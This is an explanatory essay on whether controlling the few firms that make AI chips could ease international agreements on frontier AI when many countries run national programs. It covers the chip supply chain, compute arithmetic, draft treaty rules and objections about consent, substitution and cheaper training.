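# AI chip supply chokepoints and the problem of many national AI programs

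## The many-programs problem and how AI chips are made

The many-programs problem is the claim that each additional national frontier AI program makes an international agreement on AI harder to reach and verify. A frontier program is a public or private effort to train AI models near the current limit of capability. Some researchers fear that people will lose control of such models, or that a race to build them will end in war, and have drafted agreements to limit their development. These drafts tend to start with the United States and China, but a pact between those two would no longer be enough if ten or twenty countries ran frontier programs. One suggested workaround is to put the limits on the chips that every program needs, because only a handful of firms make them.

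*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) names only the United States and China as countries where frontier AI is being developed. A 2020 study cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, but it counted research programs rather than frontier developers, and such a program may not own a large computer.

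The many-programs problem is mostly a worry about the future, and writers disagree about how likely it is to arise. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, distinguishes weak AI sovereignty, where trusted allies keep some control over the data, computing, talent and energy behind a country's AI, from strong sovereignty, where all of it is domestic. He expects states to drift towards the strong form because any dependence on foreigners will come to look like a weakness, and he expects cooperation to shrink as they do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) doubts that most states could achieve strong sovereignty. It calls frontier training unrealistic for a country with little or no AI capability and predicts that the gap will widen, although it also treats the withdrawal of the most capable models from users outside the United States in June 2026 as a warning to every dependent state.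 Both may be right, since many governments could want a frontier program but few manage to build one. The outcome is least clear for rich countries that already have some AI industry.

### Why numbers matter

In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Kenneth Oye asked why states with common interests so often fail to act on them. One of his answers was the number of players, and his reasons apply fairly directly to AI. More national AI programs mean more parties to satisfy, more places to inspect, and more chances for one party to gain by staying out.

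Negotiators have to find terms that suit every state, and each state has its own view of the danger and its own hopes for the technology. Oye compared the Cuban missile crisis, which two governments had to settle, with 1914, when it was far harder to work out which actors mattered and what they wanted. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar point about AI developers: as more of them become able to build advanced systems, their beliefs, values and incentives will vary more, and some will tolerate risks that others would not. Treaty design can ease this a little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting work towards superintelligence. They want nearly every country to join, but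 they would have the agreement run by a council that starts with two members, the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve a change. This probably does less to persuade countries to join, since a country with its own frontier program will ask why it should accept rules that two others can rewrite.

Each new program also makes inspection harder, because it adds data centres under another government's jurisdiction that inspectors must find before they can check them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) refers to hundreds or thousands of medium and large data centres (those above about 5 megawatts). Most contain no AI chips (on a 2024 estimate, over 80% of data-centre power went to other work), and some run classified government networks that no state will readily open to inspectors. *Verifying International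 Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspections work less well when a developer spreads training over many small sites, though whistleblower programs and custody records for chips could still reveal it. The number of programs is only loosely related to the number of sites, since one large country may have more data centres than ten small ones, but each additional country does add a government whose permission inspectors need.

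The incentive to stay out is the most serious of the three. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest actor would catch up, likely in a couple of years. A limit makes catching up easier because the leaders stop advancing, or nearly stop, while the outsider continues. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a case where a state outside the agreement, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a site for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice so that they can stay ahead.

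Punishing only the offender also gets harder as more states take part. Between two players, a state can answer a breach by breaking the rules in return, and only the offender suffers. Oye gave the example of twenty prisoners who must all keep silent. One confession convicts everyone, so a threat to confess next time punishes the loyal prisoners along with the traitor. Recent economic models of AI competition also suggest that restraint can become harder, though they describe firms, not states. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites one model in which splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more competitors shifts those resources towards speed, and another, with two firms, in which hidden capabilities make it harder to hold back.

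Cooperation among many states is still possible. In repeated games, any number of players can sustain cooperation if they value the future enough. Oye's case rests on practical problems that get worse as the number of states grows, such as poor information, impatient or badly governed members and clumsy punishment. Power is also uneven. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in almost every other state by offering security and access to computing, or by imposing sanctions. If so, a tenth national program would matter much less than a second.

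Oye listed several ways to make cooperation easier, including reducing the number of players who must cooperate. Acting on chips would be a strategy of this kind. Whether it could work depends partly on how the chips are made.

### From design to data centre

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's B300 is a current example. "Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon (a die) or the finished device with several dies inside.

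Nvidia's engineers design the processor, deciding how many arithmetic units it will have, how fast they will run and how data will reach them. Nvidia then sends the design to TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, which makes the chip. The other large American designers, AMD, Google and Amazon, also send their designs to TSMC.

**EUV lithography.** TSMC prints the circuit onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. For the finest features it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that can do this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Manufacturers can get close to the same result with older machines by exposing a layer several times, but this is slower and more expensive.

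**Logic fabrication.** TSMC builds up the circuit layer by layer, using lithography and many other operations, then cuts the wafer into logic dies, which do the computing. A die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, and larger dies are more likely to contain a flaw that ruins them. Nvidia therefore put two large dies side by side in one device in its Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. The names of manufacturing generations, such as "5 nm" or "3 nm", no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process.

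**High-bandwidth memory.** A chip's arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait by stacking memory dies so that a large amount of memory fits beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only companies that make it in volume. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as its earlier H200. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of what the four American designers spent on chip components.

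**Advanced packaging** then joins the processor and memory. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the logic dies and memory stacks sit next to each other on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with thousands of tiny wires. Conventional packaging cannot fit so many connections into the space. Advanced packaging was the tightest constraint on the supply of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became the tightest later in 2025.

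**Server assembly.** The finished accelerators go into servers and racks, along with networking and cooling equipment. Nvidia's NVL72 rack links 72 accelerators so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine.

**Data centre.** Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators working together, in buildings supplied with as much power as a small town. Many AI developers rent computing from cloud companies, so an AI program in one country can use chips in another.

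AI chips are a small part of what the semiconductor industry makes. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute with authors on the Sastry paper, estimates that in 2022 high-end data-centre AI chips were under 1% of chips made with advanced processes and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Demand has grown enormously since then, but a rule on these chips would still not affect phones or cars.

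### FLOP, H100-equivalents and the size of a training run

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, which is to say one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Two quantities with nearly the same name are easy to confuse. The speed of a chip is a rate, in FLOP per second. The size of a training run is a total, in FLOP, and researchers call it the training compute. The total follows from four numbers:

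training compute = chips × operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

The operations per second are the chip's peak speed, as listed on its specification sheet. No training run reaches that peak, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another, and they wait longer as the cluster grows. The formula must therefore include the share of peak speed achieved.

A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, accelerators that began shipping in 2022, would take about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. This assumes that each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is about two-fifths of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic or one-fifth of its peak in 8-bit arithmetic. At that rate, the cluster performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second and needs 2.5 million seconds.

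A developer can use fewer chips by running them for longer. Half as many chips would take 58 days, while 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in the original 29. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which the cluster in the example would finish in under twelve days. The formula doesn't measure the quality of the resulting model, and developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number of operations.

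Analysts compare supplies of different AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The research organisation Epoch AI divides a chip's total processing power by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e, or almost four per accelerator. H100e measures only theoretical processing power and leaves out memory, networking and software. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for example, has about half the H100's arithmetic speed but roughly the same memory bandwidth, so it may be more useful for work that depends on moving data than its H100e figure indicates.

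### Export control, verified agreement, compute cap

Discussions of chips and AI governance often run together three things that can exist without one another.

An export control is a state's decision to bar its firms from selling something, or from selling it to certain buyers, and it does not require the buyers' consent. On 7 October 2022 the United States barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and much of the equipment for making them. It revised the rules a year later. In January 2025 it went further, issuing a rule that sorted countries into three tiers: eighteen close partners with more or less free access to American chips, a large middle group with caps on quantity, and a group of adversaries with almost no access. The Commerce Department said that May that it would not enforce the rule. The caps were still export controls, because the United States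 set them alone and the countries under them had promised nothing about how they would use the chips.

In a verified agreement, the parties accept limits on themselves and let others check that they comply. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require members to locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors continuing physical access to them. An agreement can also have much weaker enforcement. Finke considers one signed by China and the members of NATO, in which no signatory can shut down another's AI development and a great power keeps its word mainly because breaking it would damage its reputation.

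A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power used in a training run or kept in one place. Scher and colleagues propose both kinds. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, a hidden group of 16 H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to pass 10^22. The limit on holdings therefore does quite a lot to enforce the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP but almost nothing to enforce the approval and monitoring rule.

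A cap also differs from a reporting threshold. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a company that crossed it only had to notify the government and share its safety tests. Sastry and colleagues use "compute caps" more narrowly, to mean physical limits on the links between chips that would keep an owner from joining too many into one machine.

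Proposals often combine the three. Scher and colleagues add export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs to their agreement to deal with states that refuse to join. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, links them more closely through a Secure Chips Agreement, which would penalize states that stay outside by denying them advanced chips. A state could import these chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

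## The argument for counting chip suppliers instead of AI programs

In a passage that Sastry and colleagues quote, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that AI would be much harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count warheads, whereas AI is digital and its main advances happen in people's heads. The case for acting on chips starts from the fact that training a frontier model still requires thousands of physical devices, which only a few firms make.

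The argument in its present form comes from the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, who explained at length why chips suit regulation better than anything else that goes into an AI model. They credit T. Hwang (2018) with recognizing earlier that computing power mattered for governance, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) had already proposed a directory of who owns each AI chip. Later authors have turned the idea into draft treaties and tested where it might fail.

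### The premises

Its holders would put the argument roughly like this:

1. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced AI chips.
2. Only a few firms can make those chips, and nobody else can start doing so quickly.
3. Inspectors can count chips and follow them from the factory to the data centre.
4. Therefore whoever governs the supply of chips governs every frontier program, however many there are.

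In support of the first premise, Sastry and colleagues note that the computing power used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, a 350-million-fold increase. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which amounts to less than a hundredfold increase over the same period. Developers seem to have made up the difference mostly by using more chips. They had good reason to, because basic measures of a model's performance improve smoothly as training compute grows, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. The premise applies only to the frontier. Matching an older model gets cheaper every year, but as long as scaling keeps improving performance, a developer who wants to lead needs more computing power than last time.

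Sastry and colleagues explain why the other ingredients of AI would be harder for a regulator to control than chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are published. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Talent is difficult to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government can do to control it. A finished model is a file that its owner can share or a thief can steal, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did. A chip is excludable, meaning its holder can keep others from using it. It also has a fixed capacity, so two developers cannot both use the whole of it at once.

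The second premise is that making AI chips involves several chokepoints, steps that so few firms can perform that whoever controls those steps controls the output. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compares these steps with nuclear technology. Each dual-use product on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Newcomers can't change this quickly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build and that the resulting shortage gives the United States more leverage. CNAS wants to use that leverage to keep chips for American companies and allies and away from China, so it supports the premise but doesn't draw the conclusion about international agreements.

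The third premise combines two of the properties that Sastry and colleagues identify, that computing power is quantifiable and that large amounts of it are detectable. Manufacturers publish their chips' specifications, so an inspector who knows the type and number of chips in a building can estimate how large a training run they could perform. Big clusters are also hard to hide. One with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking.

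Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry to track chips between the factory and the data centre. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and auditors would compare the reports. Each chip would need a physical identifier, and the researchers admit that they don't know how best to add one cheaply. A factory could also leave some of its chips unreported. The researchers think this unlikely, and suggest that inspectors could catch it by putting instruments on the manufacturing equipment or looking for undeclared purchases of materials. Anyone who wanted to avoid the registry altogether would have to build a secret factory, where it would be very difficult to make anything close to a state-of-the-art chip.

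The registry matters for the many-programs problem because it lets inspectors start with the factories. Without one, they would have to look for secret programs in every country. With one, they can do a sum:

chips missing = chips made − chips in declared data centres − chips in transit − chips destroyed

If no chips are missing, inspectors know without searching anywhere that nobody is running a secret program on newly made chips. The count works equally well for three programs or thirty, but it has to be very accurate. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, so an error of 0.1% would be 23,000 H100e. A single cluster of that many H100s, running at about 40% of peak 16-bit speed, would pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a training run, in about 30 hours.

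### A weak version and a strong version

The conclusion has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that having few suppliers makes an agreement easier to check. The strong version is that it makes agreement among the programs unnecessary, because supplier states (countries with legal authority over a firm at a chokepoint) can set the terms themselves. A buyer state, whose programs depend on chips made under another country's authority, would have no chips if it rejected those terms.

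The first three premises are enough to support the weak version. The strong version also requires supplier states to agree with one another and be willing to turn away paying customers, including some friendly states. The states they turn away must have no other source of chips. These conditions don't follow from the fact that chips are countable and few firms make them.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* states the weak version most clearly, holding that no country can monitor the chip supply chain alone. An international consortium would require checks at every chip factory, and all the member countries would rely on the results. If one of them built a new factory, the others could find out by tracking lithography machines. The Leverhulme Centre similarly argues that it may be easier to reach agreements with a handful of companies and to oversee them.

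Sastry and colleagues mostly make the weak version of the argument too, although they go further in places. They write that a handful of countries could decide which others receive computing power. They also note that coordination might become harder if many states had large amounts of it, and that this could be a motive for withholding chips from some of them. A supplier state that took this seriously might try to keep the number of programs down from the start. Sastry and colleagues do not recommend this, and they say they disagree among themselves about which of the measures in their paper, if any, would be desirable.

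Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law and AI comes closest to the strong version with Chips for Peace, a framework he proposed in 2024 and named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Its members would hold AI developers to safety standards, share the benefits of AI, and prevent countries outside the group from undercutting them. O'Keefe writes that the power of the United States and its allies to deny chips and data centres to states that don't comply "undergirds the whole agreement". According to the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology, this power comes from American and allied strength in chip design, manufacturing equipment, software and cloud computing, and from close ties with Taiwan and South Korea. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would rely on the same power.

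Both proposals still require some agreement. The United States and its allies would have to settle on a common policy, and a buyer state that wanted chips would have to accept conditions. But a buyer state could no longer block the whole arrangement by refusing to join.

Scher and colleagues combine the two versions. They think an agreement between the United States and China is necessary, and they want inspectors to monitor the chip supply because the two countries don't trust each other. For everyone else, they come close to the strong version. They believe a coalition led by the two countries, if worried enough about superintelligence, could bring other AI developers into the agreement or suppress their work until it posed no threat.

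Most proposals are closer to the weak version. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include tracking of chip production, but only three include export controls on AI chips and two include export controls on chipmaking equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips from the factory, with controls on transfers and on chip factories, would work today. However, they assess only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty, which matter more to the strong version than to the weak one.

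### The rules on supply in the draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the fullest attempt to put the argument into treaty language. A technical body with its own inspectors would do the daily work, under a council led by the United States and China.

The draft is much stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. The technical body would track sales of AI chips between members but presume that they should go ahead. Sales of chipmaking equipment would carry no such presumption and would need the consent of every council member, which at the start means both Washington and Beijing. The council would consider how likely the buyer was to divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Countries outside the agreement could expect to be refused both chips and equipment. The draft's definition of equipment extends far beyond EUV machines to include tools for depositing and etching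 layers and for testing and packaging chips.

The difference comes from how long each purchase lasts. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, so a sale to the wrong country does limited harm, but a factory can keep making chips for much longer. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry as a member, and then withdraws.

Other rules in the draft would keep the supply chain as narrow as it is now. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand a little, so that no member could build up a stockpile and then withdraw. Members would also restrict research into faster AI chips and better ways of making them, partly to prevent new methods that would let someone make chips secretly. Monitoring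 depends on chipmaking being complicated and concentrated in a few places. Scher and colleagues expect these bottlenecks to loosen with time, so they want the agreement to slow this down rather than assume that the second premise will stay true.

The last part is consolidation. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, members would have to find every group of AI chips above 16 H100e in their territory and bring it into a facility declared to the technical body. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a bigger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If a member had spread its chips over too many sites for inspectors to cover, the technical body could tell it to use fewer sites.

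The paper also presents these rules as a reason to join, because members can make, buy and use AI chips without other states treating this as a threat. The website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a version of the treaty that makes the same point. Countries outside the treaty could still rent chips in member countries over the internet, since inspectors would be monitoring those chips anyway. Members could end this access if they thought it too generous.

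### One chip, from factory to data centre

Suppose a member country has just started a frontier program and orders a rack of Nvidia B300s. Under the draft, inspectors would start tracking each accelerator before its parts were assembled. SK Hynix might make the memory in South Korea while TSMC makes the logic dies in Taiwan, and monitoring would begin at both factories. Inspectors would have few factories to watch. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that two or three plants ran the TSMC process used for most AI chips.

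Taiwan's participation would need a special arrangement, because its political status complicates signing a treaty alongside China. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues think a similar agreement could work for chips.

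Inspectors would follow the parts through packaging, testing, and assembly into a rack. The large amount of high-bandwidth memory would help them tell an AI chip from a phone processor made in the same plant. The finished rack, with 72 accelerators, would be far above the 16 H100e limit, so the buyer could only install it in a declared facility.

Both governments would then have to tell the technical body about the shipment at least 14 days ahead. They would agree with it on the route, who holds the rack along the way, and how the buyer confirms delivery. The technical body would be expected to approve, since both countries are members, but the rack couldn't leave without approval. Inspectors could watch the transfer.

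At the buyer's end, the rack would go into a building that inspectors can reach quickly, perhaps within 12 hours of an international airport. The buyer's government would record the chips' type, location, serial numbers and connections in a register, and update it at least every 90 days. From then on, inspectors would check what the chips are used for. If they couldn't be confident that nobody was using the chips for forbidden work, the owner would have to switch them off.

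The technical body would count a broken chip as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction and issued a certificate, and nobody could sell its parts without permission. Without these rules, an owner could report chips as scrap and send them to a secret site.

### What another national program would change

The new program in this example gives the technical body another buyer to monitor, another government to deal with, and more shipments to approve and buildings to inspect. The added work depends more on the number of chips and sites than on the number of national programs. If the council had limited yearly production, the new program wouldn't increase the number of chips made. Its share would come out of the same total, leaving fewer chips for other buyers.

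The program would not add a new source of chips. To make its own chips, the country would need chipmaking equipment, which it could import only if both the United States and China agreed. If they did, inspectors would monitor the new factory like any other. The country could try to develop the equipment itself, but this would take many years and run into the restrictions on research.

Controlling the chip supply is a fairly good answer to the problem of countries staying out. A country outside the agreement would avoid its limits but lose access to new chips, and could hardly catch up with the leaders without them. Chips also make it easier to punish one country without hurting the rest, which is the difficulty in Oye's example of the twenty prisoners. Regulators could reduce or stop the flow of chips to an actor that breaks the rules, as Sastry and colleagues suggest, while loyal members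 continued to receive theirs.

The penalty would be slow to take effect, however, because the offender could keep using its existing chips until they wore out or became obsolete. Scher and colleagues allow in their draft for chips that the council could disable remotely, but they don't think current technology is secure enough to rely on. The argument also applies only to programs that buy their chips from abroad. A new program in a country that could make its own advanced chips would add a supplier as well as a buyer.

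## The objections to counting suppliers

China already makes some of its own AI chips, so foreign suppliers have only partial control over one of the two countries that any agreement most needs. Critics of the supplier argument also have broader objections. They doubt that controlling chips amounts to controlling AI programs, and they expect any such control to fade as countries build substitutes or learn to manage with fewer chips. They also worry that trying to control programs through chips would push more countries to start their own.

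### Governments would still have to consent

The argument that whoever governs the supply of chips governs every frontier program leaves out the buyer's government. A supplier can refuse to ship a chip, but once the chip is in a data centre abroad, inspectors need the host country's permission to see it.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish methods that a state can use alone, such as satellite imagery and spying, from methods that need the help of the state under inspection. The first kind can reveal roughly how much computing and electrical capacity another country is building, but little about what the computers are doing, so any rule about how chips are used depends on cooperation. If thirty countries had AI programs, thirty governments would have to let inspectors in, however few companies supplied the chips.

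Some of those governments will probably refuse. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, cite France's AI Commission, which complained that President Biden's executive order on AI reinforced American dominance by slowing development elsewhere. They expect newer AI states, including Saudi Arabia, Singapore and South Korea, to be wary of an American-led system that limits their own industries. South Korea could be both a reluctant buyer and an essential supplier, because two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory are based there.

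It isn't always clear which government controls a supplier either. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where companies in the AI supply chain have their headquarters with where they produce. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to give a government control, so the governments whose help is needed may outnumber the firms.

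Supporters of the weak version can accept nearly all of this, since they only claim that having few suppliers makes an agreement easier to check. Supporters of the strong version have to show that it also makes consent easier to get. Their best reply is that if suppliers made inspection a condition of sale, a country that refused would lose access to future chips without delaying anyone else. This argument is fairly convincing for a country that has few chips and wants many, but less so for one that already has a large stock.

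Counting suppliers fails for a country that makes its own chips. Supporters answer that such countries are rare, so negotiators would need to treat only a few governments as equals. The draft by Scher and colleagues already does this by giving China a founding seat on the council. What matters would then be how many countries can make advanced AI chips, and the next objection is that this number will grow.

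### Countries that are cut off build substitutes

The best-known account of how states exploit chokepoints is *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They observe that global networks for moving money, information and goods tend to form around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather information about everyone who uses it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state also needs domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders. The United States, for instance, could collect much information from American internet companies but had no institutions for making them cut other countries off.

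These two powers correspond roughly to the two versions of the supplier argument. A chip registry would supply information, while the strong version depends on refusing to sell. But countries would agree to a registry, whereas much of the surveillance Farrell and Newman describe was secret.

They warn that the more a state exploits its position, the more others try to escape from it. Countries remain in a network only while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which include the risk of being cut off. In 2018 the United States barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its American suppliers, and this seems to have made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. China therefore had a reason to look for substitutes four years before the American chip controls of October 2022.

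Farrell and Newman expect adversaries to wear down a network slowly. They think the bigger danger is that allies leave, because allies control important hubs or could build their own. This applies especially to AI chips, since the United States depends on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. According to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026), the Netherlands and France already strongly oppose the MATCH Act, an American bill that would further restrict ASML's sales of older lithography machines to China.

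Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI chips. The London think tank argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because smugglers get round the controls and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have found ways to do more with less hardware. It concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". The paper criticises American policy towards China, which never accepted the restrictions. Members of an agreement would have less reason to evade its rules, but countries that stayed outside might behave much as China has.

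Supporters reply that countries that want a substitute may still be far from having one. Farrell and Newman call network structures "enduring, but not immutable", and they contrast these networks with the oil market, which has too many sellers for anyone to control. Advanced AI chips have far fewer sellers. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* observes that Europe's 2023 Chips Act did not produce an independent chip industry. The European example favors supporters, though, because Europe could still buy what it needed, while a country that can't buy will accept higher costs and worse chips.

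The better reply is that suppliers can use a chokepoint with restraint. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, would normally allow chip sales between members. A country with a secure supply has much less reason to spend heavily on a replacement. But it has to believe that its supply is secure, and Chatham House describes American policy as inconsistent and mercurial. The Trump administration loosened controls on some advanced chips while Congress was trying to tighten them, so even a buyer that followed every rule could worry that the policy would change again.

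### Nvidia's case for selling widely

If cutting countries off drives them to build substitutes, the obvious alternative is to keep selling to them. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) describes two ways to preserve a technological lead: dominate world markets or keep the technology from rivals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for the first in an April 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Jensen Huang*).

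Huang's case depends on software as much as on chips. Developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and their models run best on Nvidia's hardware. Switching takes time and effort, so most developers stay. Huang expects that if the United States gives up the Chinese market, Chinese developers will write for Huawei's chips and Huawei will grow large enough to compete abroad. China publishes many open models, which anyone can download, and if these ran best on Huawei's chips, countries in the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia would have a reason to buy those chips. In May 2025, SpaceDaily reported, Huang said that export controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster.

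The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China and Chinese companies built successful rivals anyway. American developers also run their models on several kinds of accelerator, which suggests that they can switch if they have to. Huang replied that people change car brands much more easily than computing platforms. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in this position, and TheZvi warns in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that he is promoting his own company, so his claims need checking, though they could still be true.

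Huang's strategy might well keep other countries dependent on Nvidia, but it would do little for an international agreement unless the suppliers asked for something in return. Buyers keep the chips they have already bought, so a supplier that sells without conditions has leverage only over replacements and later generations. A compromise would be to sell widely and register every chip. This would suit the weak version of the argument, which needs an accurate count but doesn't require denying chips to anyone. Huang doesn't propose this in the interview. He wants American and Chinese researchers to talk and try to agree on what AI should not be used for.

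### Foreign control as a reason to start a program

Buyer states may respond to control over their chips by trying to depend less on foreigners. Not all of them will try to make chips, but many could start an AI program. If they did, controls meant to address the problem of many national AI programs would increase the number of programs.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has made dependence an explicit reason for European action. She said in *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (European Commission, June 2026) that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies behind its hospitals and energy grids. The package includes measures on both chips and AI. In December she told a summit in Paris that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year.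 According to IO+, ASML and the French developer Mistral presented plans there for European computing capacity to train AI models. ASML, the only company that sells EUV machines, is also Mistral's largest shareholder, so it has a direct stake in a European AI program.

Digital Watch's *The EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package and the future of European digital power* links export controls to the European response, arguing that tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, along with American and Asian subsidies, sped up a global race for self-sufficiency. Chatham House similarly attributes the growth of sovereign AI projects partly to American unpredictability.

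CNAS counted 184 national AI projects with state backing in 67 countries and the European Union by mid-2026, 41 of them begun that year, according to UDN's *AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制*, a Taiwanese news report. The count doesn't show how many governments were reacting to chip controls. In 2026 governments seem to have been most alarmed by a restriction on AI models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its most capable models, and access did not return until early July. Mint's opinion piece *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* takes this as proof that India needs AI systems that no foreign order can switch off. If a suspension of a few weeks can cause this much alarm, permanent foreign control over chips could plausibly cause more.

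Supporters can fairly answer that most of these projects add a buyer and leave the number of suppliers unchanged. UDN cites a finding by Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, that developers used Nvidia chips to train 92% of sovereign large language models. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers found that the "sovereign" products Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI sell to governments often leave those governments dependent on American technology. Many projects also aren't frontier programs. The Mint article says India doesn't need its own equivalent of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, so a cap on the largest training runs might not affect the systems it describes.

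The same Stanford research found, however, that governments gain more control over where their systems are and whose law applies to them. These are the powers a government would use to keep inspectors out. Sovereign projects may therefore leave the supply chain as narrow as before while increasing the number of governments that have to consent.

Supporters could try to remove the motive by guaranteeing access. Bernabei and colleagues note that developing states have asked for shared computing resources so that they don't fall behind, and several of the proposed agreements offer something similar. Whether this would satisfy governments depends on who gives the guarantee, because an American one would leave them exposed to the risk they want to escape.

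### Cheaper training

Chips are a useful point of control only if developers need a lot of them. Chatham House argues that developers increasingly improve their models with better algorithms and more efficient design, without a matching increase in computing power. It adds that a country can gain a great deal by spreading smaller models through its economy, even if it never trains the largest. Huang likewise credits most advances in AI to algorithms rather than hardware.

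Suppose the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability in a given time halved every year. A model that took 10,000 H100s at the start would take about ten after a decade, which is below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e for unmonitored sites. Someone could then train that model in secret even if there were still only a few suppliers and inspectors had counted every chip correctly.

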